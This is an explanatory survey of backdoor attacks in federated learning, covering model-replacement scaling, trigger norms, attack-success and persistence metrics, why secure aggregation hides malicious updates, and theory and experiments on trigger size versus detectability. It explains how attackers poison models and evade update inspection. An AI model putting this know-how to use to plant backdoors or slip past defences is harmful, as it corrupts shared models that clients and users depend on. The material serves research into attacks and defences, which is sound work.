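# Trade-offs between backdoor attack strength and detectability in federated learning

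## What is a federated backdoor, and how are its strength and detectability measured?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each device or organization that holds data, such as a phone, a hospital or a bank, is called a client. The client trains a copy of the model on its own data and returns only the resulting changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A central server combines the changes from many clients into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the messages they type are good training data but often too private to upload.

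A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained model give the output an attacker wants when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on other inputs. In federated learning, any client can try to plant one, because the server accepts changes to the model without seeing the data used to compute them.

The attacker wants the rule to work reliably and go undetected, but these aims can conflict. A large, bright trigger is easy for a model to learn but also easy for a person to notice. A faint trigger is harder to notice, but teaching it may take a larger change to the model, which the server might detect. Papers define "strong" and "stealthy" differently, and how severe the conflict looks depends a good deal on those definitions.

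### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds a global model $G^t$ and sends it to a random sample of clients. Each sampled client $i$ trains that model on its own data, usually for a few passes, and arrives at a local model $L_i$. The client's update is the difference, $\Delta_i = L_i - G^t$. The server adds a weighted average of the updates to the global model:

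$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,\Delta_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of training examples on client $i$, and $n$ is the total across the sampled clients. The server then draws a new sample of clients and repeats the process. McMahan and colleagues named this federated averaging (FedAvg).

Many backdoor papers don't weight clients by data set size and instead give each of the $K$ sampled clients an equal share, $1/K$. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, explains that a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its data set to gain influence. Its experiments are typical in scale. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, it simulates 100 clients and samples ten per round. For next-word prediction on Reddit posts, it has 83,293 clients and samples 100 per round.

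Honest updates differ from one another because clients have different data, as when one person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts. Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution, so these clients' data are non-IID. McMahan and colleagues define the non-IID setting as one in which a single client's data may represent the overall distribution arbitrarily badly. Researchers usually simulate this by dividing a data set with a Dirichlet distribution, which gives each client a random mix of classes. The parameter α controls the skew, and a smaller α makes clients' data less alike. Dao and colleagues found α values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in published work, so two experiments described as non-IID can differ quite a lot in skew. Skew affects detection because a detector has to distinguish malicious updates from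 the variation among honest ones.

### Poisoning, dilution and scaling

Most backdoors have a target label, the class the attacker wants the model to assign whenever the trigger is present. In data poisoning, the malicious client adds the trigger to some of its training examples, relabels them with the target, and otherwise trains as an honest client would. In model poisoning, the client also interferes with the training procedure or edits the update before sending it. A trigger can be something that already occurs in ordinary inputs, so nobody has to alter the input when the model is in use. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) taught an image classifier to label cars with racing stripes as birds, and a word predictor to finish a particular sentence with a word of their choice.

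Averaging makes data poisoning less effective. Suppose ten clients have equal weight, and one returns an update $m$ that would fully install the backdoor if the server adopted it alone. Averaging reduces this contribution to $m/10$. If the nine honest updates roughly cancel, the global model's weights move about a tenth of the way towards those of the backdoored model. The backdoor may work much less than a tenth as well, since a network's output does not vary in proportion to its weights. Later rounds of honest training then gradually remove what remains of the backdoor.

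The attacker can undo the dilution by multiplying the update by ten. The average then contains $10m/10 = m$, the full backdoor update. But if $m$ was about as long as an honest update, the server now receives one update about ten times as long as each of the other nine.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced this scaling in 2018 as "model replacement", because it makes the global model close to a copy of the attacker's. In their formula, the required factor was 100 for both of their tasks. One malicious client, sampled in one round, raised the model's backdoor accuracy to almost 100%, while data poisoning alone failed in the same test. When attackers could participate repeatedly, controlling 1% of the clients in the image task was as effective as controlling 20% with data poisoning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also measured an early version of the trade-off between strength and detectability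 by varying the scaling factor rather than the trigger. Larger factors gave higher backdoor accuracy and longer updates, but factors well below 100 still gave good backdoor accuracy.

Studies disagree on whether scaling also reduces accuracy on the main task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no loss. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, found that scaling can significantly reduce accuracy, and argue that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed should never scale. Different conditions may explain the disagreement, since the attacker's model replaces the global model cleanly only to the extent that the honest updates cancel out, which they do best when training has nearly converged.

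### Two ways for a trigger to be small

A trigger can be small in its number of elements or in its magnitude. An element is one altered unit of the input, such as a pixel in an image, a word in a text, a column in a table, or a node in a graph. Magnitude is how much the trigger changes those elements, and researchers measure it with several different quantities.

For images, the usual starting point is to write the trigger as a list of changes, one per pixel, and compute a norm, a single number for the size of the list. Three norms recur:

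- $L_0$ counts the entries that are not zero, so it gives the number of altered pixels.
- $L_2$ is ordinary length: square every change, add the squares, take the square root.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest single change.

Take a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 255, and a patch of 4 by 4 pixels that raises each pixel by 24. Its $L_0$ is 16. Its $L_2$ is $\sqrt{16 \times 24^2} = 96$. Its $L_\infty$ is 24. Two very different triggers have the same $L_2$:

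| Trigger | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel, raised by 96 | 1 | 96 | 96 |
| 4 × 4 patch, each pixel raised by 24 | 16 | 96 | 24 |
| Whole image, each pixel raised by 3 | 1,024 | 96 | 3 |

A limit on $L_2$ alone would allow both a bright dot and a faint film over the whole picture. Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, use $L_0$ for sparsity and $L_\infty$ for invisibility, and keep the two separate for a similar reason. They observe that patches alter few pixels but are easy to see, while most additive triggers are hard to see but alter nearly every pixel.

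The brightness scale and the number of colour channels also need checking, because both affect these measurements. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, the $L_2$ of all three triggers drops from 96 to about 0.38. If the image is in colour and the patch raises all three channels by 24, the number of changed entries rises from 16 to 48, and the $L_2$ rises from 96 to about 166.

Pixel intensity is a different measure of magnitude. *Unmasking the Power of Trigger Intensity in Federated Learning* (Shokri Kalisa, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft, defines trigger intensity as the trigger's pixel value, from 0 to 255. When the trigger replaces the pixels beneath it, the size of the change also depends on the background. A square of intensity 200 changes a black background by 200 and a pale grey one by perhaps 10. The thesis also distinguishes the trigger's intensity in the poisoned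 training images from its intensity in the test images. The two can differ, so a stated magnitude is hard to interpret without knowing which one it describes.

Words have no brightness, so the closest counterpart to trigger magnitude in text is the length of the change in a word's embedding, the vector a language model uses to represent it. The number of elements is simply the number of inserted or replaced words.

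Papers use "trigger size" to mean different things. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced triggers split among several clients, uses it for the width of one piece in pixel columns. Dao and colleagues use it for the dimensions of a square, such as 5 × 5 pixels on CIFAR-10. *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses it for an upper limit on the $L_2$ norm of a trigger that may cover the whole image. A finding that "larger triggers work better" could mean that triggers work better when they cover more pixels or when they change the image more strongly, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

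### Measuring strength

The main measure of strength is the attack success rate, or ASR. It is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's target. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks that spread a backdoor over several clients, write it in essentially this form:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[\,f(x + \text{trigger}) = y^* \;\middle|\; y \neq y^*\,\right]$$

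where $f$ is the model, $y$ is the true label of input $x$, and $y^*$ is the target. The condition on the right matters. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the target is "bird". A model that ignores the trigger altogether will still label the real birds as birds, and would score about 10% if they stayed in the test. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report this very figure for a data-poisoning attack that had failed completely. A true ASR of 50% would likewise read as 55%. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), which proposes a defence, excludes the target class for the same reason.

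Evaluations should report clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, alongside the attack success rate (ASR). If the attacker's target label is "bird", a model that labels every input "bird" has a perfect ASR, but it is useless and its users would soon notice.

Both numbers change from round to round, but many papers report only the last round. Chen and colleagues object that the final ASR is partly luck, because the backdoor task often conflicts with the main task and makes the ASR swing widely. They propose reporting the mean and standard deviation over the last tenth of training. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* averages over the last 100 of 200 rounds. In systems without a central server, each client holds its own version of the model, so the ASR can also differ between clients. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, reports the highest ASR found on any honest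 client, a worst case that will tend to exceed an average.

Persistence is the attack success that remains after the attackers stop and only honest clients train. Lian and colleagues class success during continued poisoning as exposure rather than persistence, because it shows that the attackers can keep renewing the backdoor. Twelve of the nineteen attack studies they reviewed report no period of honest-only training.

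Some papers report persistence as the ASR after a fixed number of honest rounds, others as a lifespan, the number of rounds until the ASR falls below a threshold. The choice of threshold can greatly change the measured lifespan. If a backdoor's ASR drops from 90% to 45% in thirty rounds and then levels off at 35%, its lifespan is about thirty rounds with a threshold of 50%, the example used in *BackDFL*, but has not ended with a threshold of 30%. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which describes an attack on video classifiers, reports lifespans for five thresholds from 50% down to 20% and requires the ASR to fall below each one and stay there. This requirement is sensible because backdoors can recover. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, accuracy on the backdoor task fell soon after the attack and then rose again without further action by the attacker.

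These figures mean little unless we know how many clients the attacker controls, how often the server samples them, and how many poisoned examples they train on. Many experiments force the malicious clients into every round. But Chen and colleagues point out that if the server randomly samples a tenth of the clients each round, a given client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five particular consecutive rounds.

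### Where a defender can look

Defenders can look for a backdoor in the inputs, the updates, or the finished model, and a backdoor that is hard to detect in one of these may be obvious in another.

Input visibility is how easily a person or program can spot the trigger by examining the model's inputs. Norms give a rough measure of it. Shokri Kalisa adds three standard image-comparison scores: PSNR, based on the average squared change per pixel; SSIM, based on local structure such as contrast; and LPIPS, based on how differently a neural network responds to the two images. In federated learning, only inputs at the time of use can be inspected this way. Qiao and colleagues note that a trigger in the training data need not look natural, because only the client sees those data.

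At the update stage, the server compares client updates. An update can be abnormal in its length, its direction, or its structure, for instance when the change is concentrated in a few layers. Some defences limit each client's influence without identifying attackers. Norm clipping, for example, scales down any update longer than a set bound. Other defences use anomaly detection to reject updates that look unlike the rest. The natural measure for these is the acceptance rate, the share of malicious updates that get through. It should be reported with the acceptance rate for honest clients, because a filter that rejects every update also lets no malicious ones through.

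Non-IID data make it hard to keep the false positive rate low. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested rejecting any client whose local model performs badly. They ran 100 rounds without an attack, starting from a global model with 91% accuracy. Of the 100 honest clients, 28 submitted at least one model with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, so an accuracy filter would have rejected them at some point. The experiment used only one image task and a high local learning rate, so the proportion will differ elsewhere.

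A defender can search the finished model for traces of the backdoor. Trigger inversion methods look for a small pattern that pushes inputs of every class towards the same label, on the theory that a clean model should not have such a shortcut. Other methods prune or retrain parts of the network and check whether suspicious behaviour disappears. The outcome to measure is whether the method flags the model, or how much ASR remains after the repair.

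Papers use "stealthy" to mean any of these, and sometimes none of them. *STAIN-FL* calls an attack stealthy if it lowers clean accuracy by less than 5%, a margin set just above the normal fluctuation of 2 to 3%. Chen and colleagues also measure stealth by clean accuracy and its variance. An attack could pass either test with an obvious trigger and an update a hundred times too long. Clean accuracy shows whether ordinary users would notice a fault, but not whether a server that inspects updates would detect the attack.

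### What the server cannot see

When a company trains a model on its own premises, it can search the training set for odd examples. Gao and colleagues list this among the five main kinds of backdoor defence in centralised training. A federated server cannot do this because federated learning is designed to keep the data on the clients, and the updates they send contain no readable record of the examples used to compute them.

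Many systems also hide the individual updates, because updates can reveal users' data. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a phone keyboard. Some of the model's weights correspond to single words and change only if the user typed that word, so anyone who reads the update can see which of those words the user recently typed. The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that give it only that sum.

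Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 4. A and B agree on 7, A and C on 2, and B and C on 6. A sends 3 + 7 + 2 = 12, B sends 5 − 7 + 6 = 4, and C sends 4 − 2 − 6 = −4. When the server adds these, the random numbers cancel and it gets the correct total, 12, but it can't work out any client's value from that client's message. The real protocol does this for every entry of the update, wraps the numbers around a fixed maximum so that each message looks uniformly random, and includes a way to recover the sum when clients drop out midway.

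This protection also covers a malicious client. If A inflates its 3 to 30, the server sees the total rise to 39 but cannot tell which client raised it. It also cannot measure the length of A's update or compare its direction with B's. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that secure aggregation makes their attack easier. *CQSA* (2026) says that the server cannot see individual updates, and the survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) warns that secure aggregation does not by itself prevent poisoning.

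Some defenses work without inspecting individual clients' updates. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) cites one, FedGT, that borrows from group testing, which tests pooled samples and works out from the results which members are infected. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) examines only the averaged model. Clients measure its error on their own data, and if the error looks wrong after a round, the server lowers the reputation of the clients who took part. This should work better against sabotage than against a backdoor, since a good backdoor leaves the error on clean data almost unchanged.

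How often the problem arises in practice is uncertain. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine industrial platforms and found that five do not offer secure aggregation. However, three of those five offer homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers and can hide updates in a similar way. Seven of the nine list no defence against poisoning. Most research on detection assumes a server in a more favourable position than either group of platforms provides. In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, for instance, the server can read every update and change how it combines them.

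## Why does a weaker trigger need a larger change to the model?

A model responds to a faint pattern only if it gives that pattern a lot of weight, which usually requires a larger change to the model. This relationship is exact in a linear classifier, but most models in federated learning experiments are neural networks, which are not linear. The calculation that follows is therefore an illustration. The general relationship might hold in real systems, but the specific numbers don't apply to them.

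### The shortest weight change that works

A linear classifier multiplies each value in the input $x$ by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $w \cdot x$. Say that it assigns the attacker's target label when the score is positive. The trigger $v$ adds an amount $a$ to each of $k$ elements, so its $L_2$ norm is $\sqrt{k a^2} = a\sqrt{k}$. If the attacker changes the weights by $d$, a triggered input scores

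$$(w + d)\cdot(x + v) = w\cdot x + w\cdot v + d\cdot x + d\cdot v$$

Suppose the trigger is orthogonal to the clean data, so $v \cdot x = 0$ for every clean input, as when the trigger brightens corner pixels that are black in every clean image. Suppose also that the original weights on those pixels are zero, so $w \cdot v = 0$. The attacker wants clean scores to stay the same, which requires $d \cdot x = 0$. Only $d \cdot v$ can then raise the score of a triggered input, so it must equal $m$, the increase needed to put triggered inputs safely on the target's side.

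By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. So $m = d \cdot v \le \|d\|\,\|v\|$, and therefore

$$\|d\| \ge \frac{m}{\|v\|} = \frac{m}{a\sqrt{k}}$$

The attacker reaches this minimum by pointing the weight change along the trigger, with $d = m v / \|v\|^2$. For $m = 6$ the results are:

| Elements ($k$) | Size of each ($a$) | Trigger norm | Smallest weight change |
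| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |

More elements should therefore help the attacker, but with diminishing returns. Going from 4 elements to 16 cuts the required change from 6 to 3, but adding another 48 cuts it only to 1.5. The attacker should also be able to use fewer elements by making each one larger. An attacker who halves the size of each element needs four times as many to keep the required change the same.

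The linear formula predicts that a trigger nobody can see may leave an abnormal update, which matters for detection. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) describes two kinds of imperceptible trigger. One changes many pixels but has a very small $L_2$ norm, and the other changes a few pixels and has a modest $L_2$ norm. The formula gives a larger weight change for the trigger with the smaller $L_2$ norm, however many pixels it covers.

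The server averages updates from ten equally weighted clients, so a lone attacker who wants to install the backdoor in one round must multiply the changes of 3, 6 and 12 by ten, to 30, 60 and 120. Suppose ordinary training on the attacker's clean data adds a change of length 50 at right angles to the backdoor change. The full updates then have lengths of about 58, 78 and 130. If honest updates range from 40 to 60, only the first would have a normal length. An attacker who can participate repeatedly could instead spread the change over many rounds.

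A faint trigger may also make the finished model easier to recognise as backdoored. Xiang and colleagues' trigger inversion method flags a pair of classes when an unusually small perturbation moves most images of one class into the other. In the linear example, after the weight change of 12, a perturbation of length 0.5 raises the score by 6.

### Trigger length, direction and the clean data

Published theory also shows that longer triggers work better, but the trigger's direction and the clean data matter too. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) studies centralised data poisoning in which the attacker adds the same trigger to a fixed share of the examples and relabels them. In the paper, an attack succeeds if, as the training set grows, the model's errors on clean and triggered inputs both shrink at least as fast as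 a clean model's errors on clean inputs.

When the clean inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the best direction for the trigger is the one in which they vary least. Even in that direction, the square of the trigger's length must grow in proportion to $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. A longer trigger leaves less overlap between triggered and clean inputs, and this overlap must shrink as fast as the clean model's error does. The growth is logarithmic because a Gaussian's tails fall off exponentially with squared distance. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles $\ln n$, which raises the required length by only about 41%.

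However, Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger of any length above zero succeeds if it points in a direction in which the clean data do not vary. They think this explains why imperceptible triggers work on images, which tend to occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

This seems to contradict the linear calculation, where the corner pixels are such an empty direction and a fainter trigger still needs a larger change to the weights. But Wang and colleagues count prediction errors and let the learner make the model as sensitive as it needs to be, while the linear calculation measures how far the weights move. A trigger can therefore cause few prediction errors and still need a large change to the weights. That change may not matter in centralised training, but a federated server can measure it unless secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

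*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) assumes a learner that finds a classifier with no errors on its training set. If the clean data span only $s$ of a linear model's $d$ dimensions, any trigger orthogonal to those $s$ dimensions works, given enough poisoned examples. If enough dimensions are unused, a random direction also works, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data.

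They call the room for such extra rules memorization capacity, which is the number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which the model can assign arbitrary labels while still classifying normal data correctly. In their framework, a backdoor is impossible when the capacity for the allowed triggers is zero. Linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have zero capacity if the data fill a convex region with no gaps.

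Another theorem by Manoj and Blum comes close to formalizing the trade-off. It caps the length of the weight vector at $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the largest margin, or distance from the decision boundary, that a linear classifier can achieve on the clean data. This length is just enough to give every clean example a score of at least 1 on its correct side. The theorem also limits the trigger to length $\gamma$. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no allowed classifier can then fit the whole training set, so the learner can tell from the failure to fit that something is wrong.

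If an image scores exactly 1 and appears both with and without the trigger, the triggered copy has the opposite label and must score −1 or lower. The trigger must therefore lower the score by at least 2, but a trigger of length $\gamma$ and weights of length $1/\gamma$ can change it by at most 1. However, the theorem limits the whole weight vector, while norm clipping limits each update, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that clipping would stop an attacker who participates in many rounds.

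### What training does with a faint trigger

The formula $m/(a\sqrt{k})$ gives the shortest change that would work. Training may not produce it. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analysed linear classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights. They assume Gaussian classes and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes. For squared-error training, the weight the model learns along the trigger is approximately

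$$\frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength in the training data and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants. When $\alpha$ is large, the learned weight falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$, just as in the formula for the shortest change. When $\alpha$ is small, the learned weight is small too. The penalty makes a large change too costly, so the model mostly leaves the faint trigger unlearned. A faint trigger may therefore produce a weak backdoor and a normal update, unless the attacker pushes training harder or scales the result.

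The rise and fall also mean that a stronger training trigger can weaken the attack if the test trigger stays the same. For the 16 elements of size 0.5, a weight change of 3 was enough to raise the score by 6. If the attacker later shows the model the same pattern at a quarter of its strength, the score rises by only 1.5. Flynn and colleagues saw the same effect in a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, which they trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 with a 2 × 2 pixel trigger in 5% of the examples. With the test trigger fixed, attack success peaked at an intermediate training strength and then declined. Shokri Kalisa's distinction between the trigger's intensity in training and at test time therefore matters for predicting attack success.

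A stronger trigger can also make up for fewer poisoned examples. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned example is enough to backdoor a linear regression model if the trigger's strength exceeds a bound that grows with the size of the training set.

How much stronger a trigger must be to make up for fewer poisoned examples depends on the model. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a linear model with a single neuron that can also respond to the square of a pattern in its input. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong for the neuron, because the neuron's squared response grows much faster than a linear one as the trigger gets stronger. In a test modelled on two MNIST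 digits, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger strength, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on the neuron and 15% on the linear model. Estimates from linear models may therefore overstate how visible a trigger has to be.

According to all three analyses, triggers are better placed in directions where the clean data vary little. Seddik and Seddik write the opposite in their discussion, but their formula gives the same ranking as the results of both Wang, Kundu and colleagues and Flynn and colleagues.

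### Where the linear calculation fails

Once a trigger moves nearly every input across the boundary, making it stronger cannot raise the ASR much, although in the formula every increase in the trigger's norm helps the attacker. Pixel values also have a maximum of 255, so adding 100 to a pixel at 200 changes it by only 55. In the model that Seddik and Seddik analyse, random variation among inputs keeps the ASR below 100% however strong the trigger is, but the ceiling is at least 97.7% when the attacker poisons very few examples.

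Few triggers are exactly orthogonal to the clean data. If a trigger partly resembles ordinary inputs, the attacker can use only the part those inputs lack without changing clean scores. For example, if the attacker needs to raise the target's score by 6, a trigger of length 1 whose usable part has length 0.5 needs a weight change of 12 instead of 6. But overlap can also help the attacker. If the clean model already counts the trigger as evidence for the target and raises the score by 4, the attacker has to add only the remaining 2.

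Patches complicate this further because they cover part of the image instead of adding to it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studies compressing training sets into a few synthetic examples, gives a different reason why bigger triggers work better. In its analysis, the gap between training and test performance on triggered images shrinks as the patch grows. A patch that covers the whole image makes every triggered image identical, so the model has no variation between them to generalise across.

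Neural networks often change their answer after a tiny, carefully chosen change to the input, known as an adversarial perturbation. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) proves for one family of networks that if such perturbations exist, a backdoor exists within a limited distance of the current weights. The smaller the perturbation, the shorter that distance can be. An attacker who searches for a trigger the network already partly responds to may therefore need neither a visible trigger nor a large update. The same theorem also sets a lower limit on the weight change, which cannot be small if backdoor and clean inputs lie close together inside the network. In that case, the linear trade-off reappears.

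In a non-linear network, early layers can amplify a faint trigger or erase a bright one before it reaches the layer the attacker changes. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) derives the smallest change to one layer that produces a chosen change in the network's output. For a single input, the size of this change is the size of the required change in the layer's output divided by the norm of the layer's input. If the layer must also treat clean inputs as before, the formula implies that the attacker can use only the part of the triggered input's signal that clean inputs don't share. In this sense the linear formula still holds, but with the trigger's norm measured inside the network instead of in pixels.

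The exact result holds only if the later layers are invertible near the input. For changes spread over many layers, Evans and Tanner prove only that the size of the change must be at least the model's current margin on that input divided by a measure of how sensitive its output is to its weights.

Honest training can also gradually erase the backdoor in a deep network, because the trigger and the clean data share weights. In the linear example, clean examples never alter the weights on the corner pixels, so honest clients can neither strengthen nor erase the backdoor.

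Non-linearity can also hide a backdoor in the finished model. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) studied how sharply the loss curves as the input changes in kernel regression, a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. A backdoor adds a spike of curvature that grows with the square of its effect on the output. In a linear model, the spike appears as soon as the backdoor has a substantial effect. In a non-linear model, the backdoor can work with almost no spike if the model represents the triggered test input and the poisoned training examples as nearly the same point. Similarly, in experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as the share of poisoned examples rose, the attack became effective before the trigger could be detected from the curvature. These experiments tested finished models, so they don't show whether a server would have noticed the updates that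 produced them.

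## Do more trigger elements make the attack stronger?

More trigger elements usually make the attack stronger, but only up to a point. In most image experiments, a trigger of a few pixels fails almost completely, a slightly larger one works most of the time, and further growth adds little. One study found that oversized triggers work worse. Most of these experiments measured attack success but not detection, so they don't show how trigger size affects detectability.

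### Image triggers

Xie and colleagues designed the size test that several later studies follow. Four attackers each trained on a different piece of the trigger, and trigger size meant the width of one piece. The pieces were white strips, one pixel high on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits) and two pixels high on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 200 classes. Each attacker took part in one round and multiplied its update by 100. Xie and colleagues measured the ASR of the complete trigger just after the last attacker's round, and again 40 or 90 rounds later.

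Wider strips raised the initial ASR and its persistence until the strips were "large enough", after which neither changed much. The paper's default triggers have 16 pixels on MNIST, 24 on CIFAR-10 and 80 on Tiny ImageNet, each about 2% of the image. With strips one pixel wide, the attack on MNIST had a low ASR. A single attacker who used all four pixels also did poorly, with an ASR that fell below 10% within four rounds.

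*FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on MNIST and published the numbers. FLIP is a defence in which honest clients reconstruct likely triggers and train the model to ignore them. The experiment used a small convolutional network and 100 clients with non-IID data. The server averaged updates from ten clients per round, and each of the four attackers took part in only one round.

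| Trigger size | ASR, no defence | ASR, FLIP | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, FLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial size | 1.48% | 0.14% | 97.58% | 97.09% |
| 2 × initial | 94.31% | 0.29% | 97.57% | 96.94% |
| 4 × initial | 96.41% | 0.13% | 97.24% | 96.05% |
| 6 × initial | 97.64% | 0.76% | 97.33% | 97.23% |
| 8 × initial | 97.85% | 0.45% | 97.46% | 96.83% |

Almost all of the gain came from the first doubling. In the linear formula $m/(a\sqrt{k})$, doubling the number of elements reduces the required weight change by only 29%. The ASR can still jump because it measures how many inputs cross the decision boundary. If most triggered images are just below the boundary, a modest increase in their scores can move nearly all of them across.

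Zhang and colleagues give the sizes as multiples of the initial trigger but do not give that trigger's size in pixels. It was probably four pixels, one per attacker, because their results for FLIP at four times the initial size match those in their main experiment, and the corresponding default in Xie and colleagues' work is a strip four pixels wide. However, the undefended ASR is 80.12% in the main experiment and 96.41% in the size test. A discrepancy of this kind is far too small to explain the jump from 1.48% to 94.31%, but the small differences between the larger triggers may not be meaningful.

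Zhang and colleagues report results from at least 60 rounds after the attack, so an ASR of 1.48% could mean that the model never learned the trigger, or that it learned the trigger and training by honest clients then erased it. Xie and colleagues saw a quick decline with four pixels, which suggests that forgetting is at least part of the reason.

The size test used an attack that is easy to stop, so the low ASRs under FLIP do not show that trigger size is irrelevant to defence. In the main experiment, eight of the nine other defences that Zhang and colleagues tested also brought the ASR on MNIST below 0.5%. Attackers who took part in every round were harder to stop, and their ASR under FLIP was 1.93% on MNIST and 22.90% on CIFAR-10. Trigger size might matter more for these attackers, but the size test did not include them. The test also has no acceptance rate, because FLIP does not try to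 identify malicious updates.

### The same number of pixels in a different arrangement

Changing a trigger's size usually changes its shape and position too. Xie and colleagues tested spacing separately by moving the four strips apart without adding pixels. With the strips in the four corners of the image, initial ASR and persistence were both low on all three image data sets. They suggest that convolutional layers, which combine nearby pixels first, do not easily detect widely separated strips as one pattern. With no gap, the attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but the backdoor faded faster.

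On MNIST, the ASR also dropped sharply at a medium gap, where the lower right strip covered the centre of the image. The centre usually contains the digit, so those pixels also matter for the main task. A wider trigger can have the same problem if it extends towards the centre.

Unlike Xie and colleagues, Lian and colleagues got good results with trigger pieces placed in the corners, on CIFAR-10 and two other data sets. But they compared those pieces with a complete trigger, so their result does not directly contradict a test that compares wide gaps with narrow ones.

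A trigger's shape may affect the attack's strength even when the number of pixels and the corner of the image stay the same. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, used eight rectangular triggers of 24 pixels each, from 1 × 24 to 24 × 1, all in the top left corner. One attacker took part in every round for 200 rounds without scaling its updates. On CIFAR-10, the ASR ranged from 74.06% to 91.04% across the triggers. Each trigger also had its own target class, so some of this spread may come from the classes rather than the shapes.

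In the same study, the differences between triggers nearly vanished when the attacker took part in one round and multiplied the update by 100, with an ASR on CIFAR-10 between 98.67% and 100% for every trigger. Without scaling, a single round gave an ASR below 2% for every trigger. Different triggers can therefore look equally effective when the attack is very strong or very weak, even if they are not. This is a reason for caution about the plateau in Xie and colleagues' size test, which also used a scaling factor of 100.

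A pixel count also leaves out the trigger's colour. According to *Color Matters* (2026), colour affects the success of federated backdoor attacks, but earlier studies typically treated the trigger's appearance as fixed.

### Why might a larger trigger work worse?

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *DBA-DFL*, found a decline in ASR where earlier studies had found a plateau. They studied decentralised federated learning, in which clients exchange models with their neighbours instead of a server. Their default network has 40 clients, ten of them malicious, and the attackers form groups that each divide the complete trigger among their members. The ASR rose as the size of each piece increased from 1 to 4, then fell as it increased from 4 to 12, while clean accuracy changed only slightly.

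Liu and colleagues do not explain the fall, but it may happen because large pieces cover the object in the picture. In their tests, the attack weakened when the trigger moved over the middle of the image and recovered when it reached the far corner. In the layout they took from Xie and colleagues, two 12-pixel strips with a three-pixel gap would span 27 of the 32 columns in a CIFAR-10 image. But Xie and colleagues tested strips of about this width and saw no decline, so covering the object cannot be the whole explanation.

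The difference may come from scaling. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the attackers multiplied their updates by 100, which could hide a moderate disadvantage of large triggers. The algorithm in *DBA-DFL* has no scaling step, and the backdoor has to spread from neighbour to neighbour while honest clients keep training.

The number of poisoned images could also have changed in the size test. When Liu and colleagues compared attacks, they equalised the total number of trigger pixels in the training data by poisoning more images in some attacks than in others. If they also kept that total fixed in the size test, tripling the size of each piece would have cut the number of poisoned images to a third. They state that they changed one factor at a time, but they could have held either the number of images or the total number of pixels fixed.

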